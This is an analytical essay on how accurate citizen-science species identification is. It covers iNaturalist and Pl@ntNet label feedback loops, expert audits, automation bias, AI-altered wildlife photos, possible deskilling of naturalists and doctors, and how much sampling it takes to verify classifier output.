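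Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green-Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia* describes a 2025 study that tested the worry about credentials for plants in Western Australia. Mesaglio and colleagues recruited 50 experts to review more than 10,000 iNaturalist plant records from three national parks. The names were correct for 97% of Research Grade records and 88% of records awaiting confirmation. Plants there are hard to identify because the state has about 11,000 described native vascular plants and no complete Flora (the standard reference work that describes them all). The result makes it less likely, at least for plants, that iNaturalist's own figures are high only because its validators were lenient.

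Most of the mistakes were close, with 83% in the right genus and 96% in the right family. Sundews, which Australians photograph often, had the right name 99% of the time. In *Geleznowia*, a genus of shrubs, 28.9% of the names were wrong. Until recently botanists recognised one species in the genus, and a 2023 revision brought the number in Western Australia to seven, so an observer could have used the name accepted at the time and still been marked wrong. The experts also corrected a few of their own earlier identifications of herbarium specimens.

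### Where the checking is weakest

The forum users who went through the February 2026 results found a familiar pattern, with names least reliable for species with 100 or fewer records and most reliable for those with more than 100,000. Accuracy was below average for fungi and highest in North America, which probably has the most users. One user noticed that more recent records were less accurate, and another replied that people had had less time to correct them.

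The results depend on the organisms as well as on how many people can check them. A rarely photographed species is often hard for anyone to recognise. When iNaturalist began to allow provisional, DNA-based names for one family of fungi, it noted that many of the most photographed mushrooms belong to species without a scientific name. Tropical snails are also hard to identify. According to *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs*, identifying most species in one family requires a photograph of the shell's opening, and identifying nearly all in another requires dissection. The same article reports that the vision model typically suggests European or North American species for snails in Brazil, and that users then confirm these suggestions. Two people who agree can give such a record Research Grade, even if neither knows Brazilian snails.

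Better evidence comes from cases where new people examined records of the same organisms. The British fungus records received verdicts once verifiers were available. In Western Australia, the 50 experts increased the number of Research Grade records by 250% and identified to species more than 2,400 records that had only been vaguely identified. In both cases, many of the records already had sufficient photographs and notes but lacked someone who could use them.

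### Botanists against software, 2018 and 2019

The organisers of LifeCLEF, a series of competitions for identification software, have twice given botanists and programs the same test. *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2018) compared 19 systems with nine experts on the French flora. The test used 75 plants, many from groups known to be confusing, which a botanist and a supervised amateur had photographed with smartphones. The organisers then removed some of the pictures at random to make the task harder. The botanists could consult any book.

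Nine botanists who tried to identify 75 plants scored between 61% and 96%, with a median of 80%. The best automated system scored 84%, higher than five of the botanists. Goëau and colleagues described the best software as "close to the most advanced human expertise". That is true of its rank but generous about its errors, since it failed on twelve plants and the best botanist failed on three. With only 75 plants, three more correct answers would raise a score from 80% to 84%.

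The next year's test covered plants from the Guiana Shield and the northern Amazon, for which there was much less training data. Many of the 10,000 species in the training set had only a few pictures, and some had one. Goëau, Bonnet and Joly (2019), in *Overview of LifeCLEF Plant Identification task 2019*, gave 117 plants to five experts on the region's flora. The experts scored 67.5%, 59.8%, 37.6%, 32.5% and 15.4%, and the best of 26 systems scored 31.6%. One team had submitted its answers in the wrong format, and its corrected entry, which arrived too late to count, scored 41%, higher than three of the five experts. That team had added about 238,000 pictures to its training data, mostly scans of herbarium specimens that botanists had collected and named.

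These scores are for software from 2018 and 2019, and image classifiers have improved a great deal since. iNaturalist's more recent accuracy figure for its vision model can't be compared with them, because its staff compare the model's identifications to names that users have agreed on, "not to any 'expert' standard", as one staff member wrote in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*.

The botanists' scores are less out of date. Three of the five tropical experts correctly identified fewer than 40% of the plants, even though they had a list of the possible species and could use any reference work. Someone who knows a flora well in the forest may still be unreliable at checking photographs, which leave out a plant's smell, the feel of its leaves and often the organ needed to identify it. The organisers could mark the answers only because Marie-Françoise Prévost, a botanist who had studied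 the flora of French Guiana for more than forty years, had identified the plants in the field.

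## How wrong labels escape notice when few experts are left

Few classifiers get a test like the one Prévost made possible. iNaturalist trains and tests its vision model on names that its users have agreed on. If users agree on a wrong name, the model can learn the mistake, and the test can then score that mistake as correct.

### How an error gets back into the model

iNaturalist's model labels almost any small dark ant *Monomorium minimum*, according to *Computer vision clean-up*, a list that iNaturalist users keep of the model's recurring mistakes. If the observer accepts that suggestion and a second user agrees because the photograph looks like others under that name, the record becomes Research Grade. The photograph may then go into the next training set, which has at most 1,000 photographs of each taxon, according to iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*. That makes the new model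 slightly more likely to give other small dark ants the same name. If the record goes into the test set instead, *Monomorium minimum* counts as the correct answer even if the ant is another species.

A contributor to the forum discussion *Don't use computer vision* attributes many of the problems on the clean-up list to this loop. *ID Feedback Loop* (Upupa epops, 2018) describes a version that doesn't need a classifier, which starts when people match their photographs to pictures on Google Images without checking similar species.

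The model's entry rule makes the problem worse for lookalikes. Suppose two ant species look the same in photographs, but only one has the roughly 100 photographs a taxon needs to be included. The model can suggest only that species, so photographs of the other pile up under the wrong name, and the second species may never reach 100 of its own. A common theme in the clean-up list is a species that resembles many others but happened to be the only one with enough observations to enter the model. iNaturalist doesn't remove individual taxa from the model by hand, so somebody has to correct the records.

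One person who knows the group can often correct its wrong labels. In *Lemna minor*, a forum discussion about a duckweed that no specialist was looking after, one user estimated that fixing 500 wrong records would take a couple of hours. This user had helped with several similar clean-ups of Australian invertebrates and found that most other users then adopted the change. The clean-up list is meant for species where this isn't happening, often because few identifiers know them.

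Errors can also spread between platforms. According to the Biological Records Centre's *Image recognition in iRecord*, iRecord uses two outside classifiers, one from the plant-identification app Pl@ntNet, and can supply training data to both.

Pl@ntNet gives more weight to the votes of users who have correctly identified more species. A record becomes valid, and can train the next model, when the votes for its name have a combined weight of at least 2 and make up at least 70% of the total weight. A newcomer's vote has a weight of about 0.74, and a user who has correctly identified eight species can validate a record alone. Pl@ntNet counts an identification as correct if it agrees with the current weighted vote, so a specialist gets no credit for a right name that other users outvote.

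Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, considered letting the model vote too. If it were treated as an ordinary user, it would soon outweigh everyone else, and each new model would train mostly on the previous one's answers, which they call "a dangerous feedback loop". They therefore tried giving it a fixed weight of 1.7, too little to validate a record by itself. But adding one newcomer's weight of 0.74 brings the total to 2.44, which is enough, and the newcomer may only have accepted the model's suggestion. The version that did best in their tests counts the model's vote only when its probability is at least 0.7. Lefort and colleagues advise against using this version without recalibration, because the model's highest scores were overconfident on records where users disagreed.

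### What the test score measures

For each large group of organisms, iNaturalist tested a 2024 model on 1,000 random Research Grade records that the model had not trained on, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the name users had given the organism. Leaving out the training records prevents the model from scoring well by memory, but it doesn't expose a mistake that users make repeatedly, because the test photographs carry the same wrong name as the training photographs. The model also can't outscore the users on this test, even if it is better than they are at identification. In *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a staff member acknowledged that the model might be better than users at identifying insects, but that iNaturalist had not shown this.

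A worked example shows how far the model's test score can be from its true accuracy. Suppose 95% of the test labels are right, which is iNaturalist's own estimate for Research Grade records. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the model gives the right name for 98% of the correctly labelled records and repeats the wrong name for 90% of the wrongly labelled ones.

Agreement with the labels = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.976

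True accuracy, at most = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936

The model scores 97.6%, but it identifies at most 93.6% of the records correctly. It reaches 93.6% only if it gives the correct name every time its answer differs from a wrong label.

Now suppose the model's mistakes are independent of the users' mistakes. The model then correctly identifies 98% of records, whether or not they are mislabelled, but is marked wrong whenever its correct answer differs from the label. Its score is about 93.1%, or very slightly more if it sometimes gives the same wrong name as the label by chance.

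| What the model does with wrongly labelled records | Test score | True accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats 90% of the wrong names, corrects 10% | 97.6% | 93.6% | +4.0 points |
| Repeats half, corrects half | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0 |
| Corrects 98%, with errors independent of the users' | 93.1% | 98.0% | −4.9 points |

When some test labels are wrong, the difference between a model's test score and its true accuracy is the share of labels that are wrong, multiplied by the difference between the fraction of those wrong labels the model repeats and the fraction it corrects. A developer who relied on the test score could therefore choose a model that copies users' mistakes over an independent model that is right more often.

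The score becomes less informative where the labels are worse. For the better-recorded European fungi, iNaturalist found 81% of Research Grade names correct. If we use that figure and keep the two invented ones, the score would be 96.5% and the true accuracy at most 81.3%. The score is about one point lower than in the original example, while the accuracy is about twelve points lower.

A real model may be closer to the top or the bottom of the table, depending on the kind of errors in its labels. Accidental errors are scattered over many wrong names, so they have little effect on a network trained on thousands of photographs. But people who confuse two lookalike species tend to make the same mistake each time, and the network learns it.

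Lefort and colleagues did use an outside standard. They found 98 botanical experts among Pl@ntNet's users and treated the species names those experts gave as correct for 26,811 records. Pl@ntNet's weighted vote matched the experts on 99% of these records, and a simple majority matched on 97%. Both figures are probably too high, because the votes being tested seem to have included the experts' own. About a third of the records apparently had no other vote, so any method that accepts a single vote would automatically match the experts on them.

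### How far suggestions sway identifiers

If people see the model's suggestion before they name a record, their mistakes will tend to match the model's. Estimates of how many wrong labels go unnoticed depend a good deal on how strong this tendency is, but most experiments on it use tasks other than species identification.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with different proportions of dark and light cells. The simulated AI was wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. People who had its advice misclassified 32% to 35% of these, compared with 4% for people who worked alone. The advice helped on samples with 40% dark cells, where it was right. Error rates on those were 3% to 5% with the advice and 13% without it. In a similar experiment, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people still made the AI's error more often than an unassisted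 group after the advice stopped. A second iNaturalist user may therefore not be an independent check, even if they didn't see the AI's suggestion for that record.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong table cell, but only 31% of errors that required knowing the rules for what counts as an emission. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have made without them. But it suggests that non-specialists miss mistakes that take knowledge to see, and confusing similar species is a mistake of this kind. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when they have all seen the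 same suggestion, and Research Grade relies on such agreement.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from an aircraft-identification test. People rejected correct advice from an AI more often than they followed wrong advice. They switched to a wrong answer on its advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. However, these participants answered before they saw the advice, while an iNaturalist observer can look at the suggestion first.

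*Image Recognition as a “Dialogic AI Partner” Within Biodiversity Citizen Science* (Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues, 2024) tested species identification itself, with photographs of 22 British bumblebees. The control group used an interactive key of visible features. The other group used the same key plus the model's three likeliest species, which changed as the user entered features such as the stripes on the thorax. Both the people and the model became more accurate when each received information from the other and they could still reach different answers. The model on its own was right for 51.9% of images, so a user who accepted its top suggestion every time would often have been wrong. These results probably don't carry over to iNaturalist, where users can click a button to agree with a suggestion without examining the animal's features. None of these experiments measured how often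 iNaturalist users accept a wrong species name that they would otherwise have rejected.

### Rare species and old names

Errors on rare species barely change a classifier's average accuracy. If ten of 1,000 test records belong to rare species, getting all ten wrong lowers the model's accuracy by one percentage point. iNaturalist expects differences of up to about two points from choosing a different batch of training photographs, so a one-point drop would give nobody a reason to investigate.

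Lefort and colleagues calculate precision and recall for each species and then average over species, so that a rare plant counts as much as a common one. This works only if somebody has correctly named the rare plants in the test set. If users have labelled every photograph of a rare species as a common one, the rare species has no test records and can't lower the average. Such mistakes are likely because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, models tend to mislabel rare species as common ones.

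Strict agreement rules can also remove entire species from the data. Among records where Pl@ntNet users disagreed, a two-thirds rule like iNaturalist's kept 41% of the species that the experts had identified, while the weighted vote kept almost 90%. A model trained on the remaining records can't identify the missing species.

Labels can also go out of date when taxonomists split a species. *If AI writes the paper, who validates the plankton?* (Calbet, 2026) gives the example of *Acartia margalefi*, a copepod (a small crustacean) that biologists counted as *Acartia clausi* until Alcaraz described it as a separate species in 1976. Telling the two apart requires checking fine details, including the fifth swimming leg. Older counts of *A. clausi* may therefore include both species, and only someone with the original specimens could separate them. A classifier trained and tested on such counts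 could confuse the two species without the error showing in its test results.

### Fabricated images

In July 2026 Alexander Lees, a bird specialist at Manchester Metropolitan University, and colleagues including iNaturalist staff warned that AI-generated and AI-edited pictures could contaminate the databases that researchers use. The Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk* describes one of their cases. A photographer in central Brazil asked an AI tool to make a picture of an epaulet oriole "look better", and the tool added parts of a red-winged blackbird, a North American bird. This created a false first record for Brazil, which iNaturalist later hid. According to Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code*, Lees and colleagues made a similar picture with Google's Gemini and thought it might fool an expert or a classifier.

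Users have flagged only about 1,400 of more than 610 million images on iNaturalist for AI use, or roughly two in a million. This counts only the images people noticed, and noticing them can take a specialist. Kris Anderson, who has made more than 26,000 identifications on iNaturalist, recognised a generated picture of a dead leaf mantis from its head, antennae and markings. Lees spotted a fake willow tit in Scotland from its deformed feet and beak. Many birdwatchers might eventually have caught the willow tit, but far fewer people know what a Malaysian mantis's antennae should look like.

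eBird, a database of bird sightings, now prohibits AI-generated media and warns that enhancement tools can alter anatomy while seeming only to sharpen a picture. A photographer who doesn't realise this could break the rule in good faith. *Synthetic Species* (2026) wants the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature, which sets the rules for naming animals, to ban AI-generated images from taxonomy.

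Such fakes are much older than AI. Ryan describes the Charlton brimstone, a butterfly that James Petiver described in the early 1700s and that was in the scientific literature under Linnaeus by 1763. The entomologist Johann Christian Fabricius later examined the specimen and found that somebody had painted the spots on an ordinary brimstone. For an edited photograph, the nearest equivalent to the specimen is the original file, which perhaps only the photographer has.

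### From a wrong record to a wrong map

Species distribution models predict where else a species could live by relating the places where people have found it to conditions such as climate. Calbet cites a 2015 paper by Costa and colleagues which showed that misidentified species distort these predictions. Calbet also cites a 2008 paper by Bortolus on "error cascades", in which a taxonomic mistake passes into ecological interpretation and then into management.

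An example from the *Lemna minor* discussion shows how such a cascade could start. The eastern mosquitofish is native to New Jersey, but the western mosquitofish is far more common there. One user said that iNaturalist had 140 New Jersey records of the eastern species and that probably fewer than ten were right, because people assume that any mosquitofish they find is the native one. If so, a distribution model built from those records would mostly show where the western species lives, and a wildlife manager might conclude from it that the native species was doing well.

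The user does not mention any model or manager using the mosquitofish records, so the records may never have reached either. The count of errors is also one person's estimate, and this user was collecting verified observations to test it. Another participant said that people had published national lists of bees from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility's data, assuming that perhaps 5–10% of the names were wrong, when the figure is more than 90% in some groups. This participant did not name the lists. Researchers can trace a wrong label to a decision only if someone recognises the mistake, so the cases they trace will always be a poor guide to how often wrong labels affect decisions.

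### Calbet's case for plankton

Albert Calbet, a marine biologist in Barcelona, argues that checking will become the bottleneck in plankton research. Imaging instruments already photograph particles faster than people can sort them, and AI reduces the work of sorting, coding and writing. Somebody still has to know whether a particle is an animal, a fragment of one or a piece of debris, and whether the training categories were sound. Calbet thinks scientific institutions had been neglecting these skills for decades, and that AI has revealed the problem rather than caused it.

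The article is an argument and contains no new data. Calbet has also spent a career on the skills it defends. But it does make three predictions that others could test:

1. Expert-checked reference material, rather than the number of images, will limit progress. Datasets with better curation, a record of expert checks and clear estimates of uncertainty should give more stable ecological conclusions.
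2. The damage from errors will depend heavily on which organisms people or software confuse. A modest error rate may hardly change an estimate of total biomass, but it could badly distort conclusions about food webs, blooms or carbon flows if the confused organisms play different ecological roles.
3. Hypotheses and sampling plans from AI will be most useful when people with field, taxonomic and experimental experience have reviewed them.

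The prediction about biomass and food webs looks the easiest to test. Researchers could add realistic errors to an existing dataset, as Calbet suggests, and see which conclusions change. They would first need an audit by someone who can identify the organisms to learn which errors are realistic.

The prediction about curated datasets needs a better measure than stability. If every laboratory had counted *Acartia margalefi* as *A. clausi*, their results could have been stable and still wrong. Calbet also proposes blind expert audits of automated datasets, which would be a stronger test because the experts would identify the organisms without seeing their existing labels.

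## Whether delegating identification weakens the skill

A blind audit works only if the auditors can identify organisms without seeing a suggested name. Many biologists and teachers worry that people who let software identify organisms for them will lose that ability or never gain it. The shortage of taxonomists is poor evidence for this, because most documented losses came before identification apps. The worry also covers three different effects, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported the others.

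### Loss, failure to learn, and deference

Experts who leave identification to software may lose some of their skill through lack of practice, and newcomers who start with the software may never learn to identify species themselves. Both are forms of deskilling. People whose skill is intact can still show automation bias, deferring to the software and accepting a wrong name that they would have rejected if they had examined the specimen alone.

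Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, likewise distinguish reviewers who defer to an aid from reviewers whose competence has deteriorated. The two problems call for different remedies. Hiding the software's suggestion until the verifier has answered could reduce deference, but it would not help a verifier who no longer knows the species.

To show that experts lose skill, researchers would test them without the tool before and after months of routine use, on equally difficult material, and compare them with experts who had kept working unaided. To show that newcomers fail to learn, they would randomly assign beginners to learn with or without the tool, then take it away and test everyone some weeks later. To measure deference, they would leave the tool on, show people wrong suggestions, and compare how often they accept them with how often people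 who see no suggestion make the same mistake.

### Teachers for and against the apps

Sandra Saura, who lectures in ecology at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, bans plant-identification apps in class. Saura says in AlgorithmWatch's *Plant-identifying apps* that a student with a magnifying glass, a book and a key may spend half an hour looking closely at one plant's flowers and fruit, and will then remember the plant, while a student with an app skips that observation. Artur Lluent, of the Catalan government's flora protection service, also argues that people remember little about a plant if identifying it takes very little effort.

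Manuel De la Estrella, a botany professor at the University of Córdoba, is more worried about false confidence. When teachers hand out five plants in class, students use their phones to identify them and are nearly always right, because the teachers bring common plants. De la Estrella fears that the same students will later survey a highway route by taking a few photographs. De la Estrella and colleagues tested four apps on the flora of Andalusia and found that they were right about half the time for common plants and always failed for endemic ones, which grow only in that region. De la Estrella's team has responded by putting more effort into teaching with specimens, microscopes and books. Of the people AlgorithmWatch interviewed, only Saura mentions a ban. They all describe what they have seen in their own work, and none compared students who used apps with students who didn't.

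Brun and Zimmermann (2026), in *Automated species identification tools as biodiversity teachers*, argue that identification apps can strengthen the skill. Beginners get little use from a key until they know its terminology and have some overview of the main plant groups, whereas an app gives them a name immediately. In central Europe, the app is usually right about common and conspicuous plants, the ones that tend to attract beginners. If it doesn't narrow the plant down to one species, it normally leaves a few candidates that a non-expert can check in a field guide. Brun and Zimmermann also hope that apps will open up groups such as moths, which only a handful of experts can now identify.

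Brun and Zimmermann's piece is a conference abstract without any data on learning, and they are developing identification tools for Switzerland themselves. Both sides start from the fact that apps identify common plants well. Brun and Zimmermann think early success will encourage people to go further, while De la Estrella thinks it will lead them to trust the app with plants it can't identify. Both effects could occur in different people.

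Truong and Van der Wal also expect apps may draw people into research and learning, but they list better knowledge of biodiversity among the outcomes that researchers still need to study. Recruitment probably depends on the app. Five popular apps from academic citizen-science programmes account for about a third of nature-app downloads. Such programmes depend on a community of users, so a beginner can meet people who know more. Paid apps mostly sell identification as a service, and a customer may learn a plant's name without meeting another naturalist.

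Earlier inventions also changed what naturalists needed to know. *Birdwatching in the digital age* (Lundquist, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) describes how binoculars and telescopes let birdwatchers see more, and how compact discs helped them learn songs by making recordings easy to find and replay. Birdwatchers using these tools still had to name the bird themselves, but Merlin, an app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, names it for them from photographs and sounds. Lundquist and colleagues do not settle how well Merlin's users learn.

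### What beginners learn from identification apps

Pankiv and Kloetzer (2024), in *Does Using Artificial Intelligence in Citizen Science Support Volunteers’ Learning?*, came closest to running the right experiment for newcomers. They randomly divided computer science students with no background in ornithology into three groups. One used Merlin, one recorded birds in eBird and had to identify them without automatic help, and a control group used neither app. All three took a test of bird knowledge before and after. Even a short time in the project improved the beginners' knowledge of familiar local birds, but the eBird users did better than the Merlin users on the final test.

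In *The power of suggestion*, an article for a Californian birding organisation, Nakano reports that some participants thought they had learned more when they had to search for the answer. Searching made them slow down and compare details, which fits Saura's reasoning. Nakano also reports that 26% of the eBird group did not "pass and finish" the final test, compared with 6% of the Merlin group, but the wording leaves it unclear whether these people failed or dropped out.

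If the people who struggled in the eBird group dropped out, that group's average may be too high. Suppose, with invented figures, that those who finished averaged 70% in the eBird group and 67% in the Merlin group, and that the dropouts would have scored 50%.

Whole eBird group = 0.74 × 70 + 0.26 × 50 = 64.8%

Whole Merlin group = 0.94 × 67 + 0.06 × 50 = 66.0%

In this example, the Merlin users would have learned slightly more as a group. If the 26% instead took the test and failed, searching for the answer worked well on average, but more people failed to learn from it. Pankiv and Kloetzer suggest that AI may keep volunteers in a project while teaching them less.

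A smaller experiment seems to favour the software. In *AI-Assisted Binoculars Improve Learning in Novice Birders* (2025), biologists at the University of Tübingen tested binoculars that connect to Merlin and display the bird's name in the field of view. Twenty people, mostly novices, looked at 20 species of stuffed or model birds. Each person had the AI on for ten species and off for the other ten, and the researchers varied which ten. People's knowledge improved only for the species they had seen with the AI on.

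With the AI off, however, participants had no field guide, key or person to consult, so they couldn't learn a name they didn't already know. With it on, they wrote down its answer three times for each bird, and that answer was right more than 90% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that people remember some of the names they are given, but not whether they would have remembered more if they had found the names in a book. It also didn't retest them weeks later.

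Feike, Pollin and Retzlaff-Fürst (2022), in *Improvement of student's plant species knowledge by different identification methods*, compared an app with a book. Thirty biology students received two local plants a week for nine weeks. They identified six of the 18 species with the app Flora Incognita and six with a printed nature guide, and learned the other six from a five-minute talk by a teacher. At the end of the semester, they tried to name all the plants from pictures. Their naming improved significantly for the species learned through the app and the talks, but not for those identified with the nature guide. Feike and colleagues had expected little from the app because taking a photograph requires so little engagement with the plant.

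Students didn't learn most of the plant names with any method. In 331 of 462 cases, the student couldn't name the species before or after, and in only 55 did a student learn a new name. Feike and colleagues conclude that the app was better than the book, but they tested each method's before-and-after change separately. Finding a significant change for one method but not another doesn't establish that the two differ. The result still counts against the view that people learn nothing from an app, and students were tested after a longer delay than in the binocular experiment.

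These experiments tested whether people could name familiar birds or species they had just practised, which is only a small part of what a verifier needs. Verifiers must also recognise species they rarely see and notice when somebody else's plausible name is wrong. A person could learn twenty names from an app without learning which features separate similar species.

Pernat, Gathof and colleagues (2023), in *Citizen Science Apps in a Higher Education Botany Course*, measured something closer to the full skill. Students in Berlin recorded every plant they could find in 4 m × 4 m grassland plots, using Pl@ntNet in April and printed keys in June. The researchers compared the students' lists with those of a leading local botanist who had surveyed the plots the year before. The botanist found an average of 37 species per plot, and the students found 12 to 14. With either tool, the students missed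 more than three-quarters of the botanist's species, and 12% to 23% of their identifications were wrong.

Bachelor's students took a two-week identification course between the surveys, and afterwards they reported fewer species that don't grow in Berlin or in dry grassland. The Master's students, who already had some experience and took no such course, did not improve significantly. Pernat and colleagues credit the course for the improvement and could not show that the students learned anything from using Pl@ntNet. But they changed the tool and the season at the same time, so they can't rule out a benefit either. They call the results preliminary and recommend separate groups for the app and the keys, with knowledge tests before and after.

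### When the suggestion is wrong

The bumblebee study by Sharma and colleagues also offers some evidence about whether users defer to the model. For some photographs, the model's first three suggestions did not include the correct species. If users simply deferred, they should have done worse on those photographs than people who had only the identification key.

| Photographs | Correct with the key alone | Correct with the key and AI suggestions |
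|---|---|---|
| Easier set, right species among the first three | 65% | 69% |
| Easier set, right species missing | 35% | 41% |
| Harder set, right species among the first three | 50% | 65% |
| Harder set, right species missing | 59% | 59% |

Users did no worse when the model left out the right species, and they gained most on the harder photographs when the model included it. However, Sharma and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two versions of their website. The site offered the key alone until 2020 and the combined version afterwards, so different kinds of people may have used each. The model left out the right species for only 18 photographs. The interactive design also encouraged independent thought, and the website told users after each photograph whether they were right. Sharma and colleagues think this helps people learn, but they measured accuracy while the suggestions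 were on the screen, not what users could do later without them.

The misnamed Brazilian snails on iNaturalist suggest that people defer more in ordinary use. Expertise may not prevent this. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts also follow incorrect advice from decision aids and miss problems that the aids fail to flag, and that neither training nor instructions had prevented these errors. The review covers automated decision aids in general, so it doesn't show how often a botanist or an entomologist accepts a wrong name.

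### Doctors who used AI on some days

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study is described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, studied Polish specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The specialists' clinics introduced software that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, on the live image, but it was available only on some days. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without it, a relative fall of about a fifth.

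This study is close to the test that species identification needs, because it measures what practised people detect without the tool. Its main weakness is the lack of random assignment. Gan and Gan point out that such an observational study can't by itself separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients.

The detection rate is the share of examinations that find an adenoma, so it depends partly on how many patients have one. Suppose doctors find an adenoma in 80% of the patients who have one. The detection rate would be 28.4% if 35.5% of patients had adenomas and 22.4% if 28% did, with no change in skill. That would be a large shift in patients, so a change in the mix of patients seems more likely to explain part of the fall than all of it.

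Reduced effort is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers suggest that continuous exposure to AI tools can make clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without them. A doctor who is only paying less attention can still recognise an adenoma, and might recover as soon as somebody points out the lapse. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised over 2,000 examinations. Whatever the cause, the doctors would detect less when the software was off, and that may matter more to patients than the reason.

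Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the findings suggest that even highly skilled professionals may get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, is more cautious and says further studies must confirm the effect. To separate changes in skill from changes in case mix, researchers could show doctors the same recorded examinations before and after the software arrived, and do the same with doctors who never used it.

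### Accountants and pilots

Longer exposure to automation can leave people unable to do some of their work without it. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, studied accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. Scientific American reports that when their employer withdrew the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, which suggests that the important factor is lack of practice, not the kind of software.

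Automation weakens some parts of an airline pilot's skill more than others. Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control of the aircraft better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. A broader 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues likewise found that unused skills decay faster for cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than for physical tasks.

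Recent practice also seems to matter more than long experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying predicted performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. This comparison was also observational, and pilots who fly more may differ in ways besides practice.

Identifying a species is mostly a cognitive task that demands accuracy, so research on pilots suggests it is one of the more vulnerable skills. But that comparison applies only if identifiers stop practising. A volunteer who checks hoverfly photographs for iRecord every week is still identifying hoverflies, even if software suggested the names. Identifiers lose practice when software accepts records that nobody then looks at. Under selective classification, the verifier sees fewer easy cases and a higher proportion of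 hard ones, which could weaken or strengthen the skill.

### Programmers learning with an assistant

The strongest experiment on newcomers outside species identification comes from programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a task using a programming library (a collection of ready-made code). All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%.

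The comparison was fairer than in the Tübingen binocular experiment, because the people without AI still had good ways to find the answer. The group with AI did particularly badly on questions that required diagnosing errors in code, the programming skill closest to verification. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says people can perform at a high level by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing their own.

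How much people learned also varied with how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin randomised only access to it, though, so people who used it differently may also have differed in other ways. The quiz covered one task, and Gan and Gan treat the trial as evidence about how people form a skill, not as an estimate of how an established checking skill deteriorates.

### What holds for species identification

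In species identification, only the effect on newcomers has direct experimental support, and that support is thin. In Pankiv and Kloetzer's trial, beginners learned less with Merlin than with eBird, and the programming trial makes that result more believable. But the students who used Flora Incognita did learn some plant names, so a more defensible claim is that beginners learn less, rather than nothing, when an app replaces a search they would otherwise have made themselves. Many people who download an app would never have opened an identification key, and the app may be their only way of learning species.

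People's deference to decision aids in general is well established. Naturalists have documented cases of it in species identification, but nobody can yet give a rate, and the bumblebee results suggest that a well-designed website can keep it low. The idea that practised identifiers lose skill is inferred from evidence about doctors, accountants and pilots. It is plausible, especially for people who stop examining specimens, but the evidence doesn't justify telling an experienced botanist that using Pl@ntNet will make them worse at botany.

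A direct test would not be expensive. Recording schemes could send their verifiers a set of unlabelled photographs each year, matched for difficulty, and compare verifiers who routinely see software suggestions with those who don't. The turnout for iNaturalist's accuracy experiments suggests that schemes should be able to find participants for well-known groups such as birds and flowering plants. For groups with only one or two experts in a country, there would be too few people to compare.

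## Checking a large output with few expert hours

Verifiers who have kept their skill still face more output than they can examine. In 2021, recorders in Olympic National park, in Washington State, collected 18,568 hours of sound, and BirdNET labeled about 9.7 million three-second clips with the names of 29 bird species. In *Passive Acoustic Data as Phenological Distributions*, Clapp, Tingley and colleagues (2026) report that expert review of 5,800 of these clips took about 160 hours, or roughly 36 clips an hour. At that rate, one person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 150 years to check all 9.7 million.

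A project can check a sample to estimate how often the classifier is wrong, or use selective classification, which gives people only the doubtful cases.

### How many checks a claim takes

In a simple random sample, every record has the same chance of selection. If an expert checks 200 random clips labelled as one species and finds that 190 are labelled correctly, the estimated precision is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%. The interval's width depends on how many clips the expert checks and hardly at all on the size of the archive, so with the same result it would be about as wide for ten million labels as for ten thousand.

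Stricter claims take more checks. Suppose that exactly 99% of a species' labels are correct. The chance that n random clips in a row are all right is then 0.99ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that precision exceeds 99%, the expert needs a run of correct clips so long that it would have at most a 5% chance of happening in this case:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

That means 299 checks without an error, or 473 if the expert wants to allow for one. The table gives the expert time needed at other levels, for 100 species at the Olympic reviewer's speed.

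| Precision to show | Checks per species, with no errors | Hours for 100 species |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 80 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 163 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 825 |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 | 8,262 |

Even 825 hours is optimistic, because a classifier that only just meets the claimed precision will usually fail the test. If its true precision is 99.5%, the chance that all 299 clips are correct is 22%.

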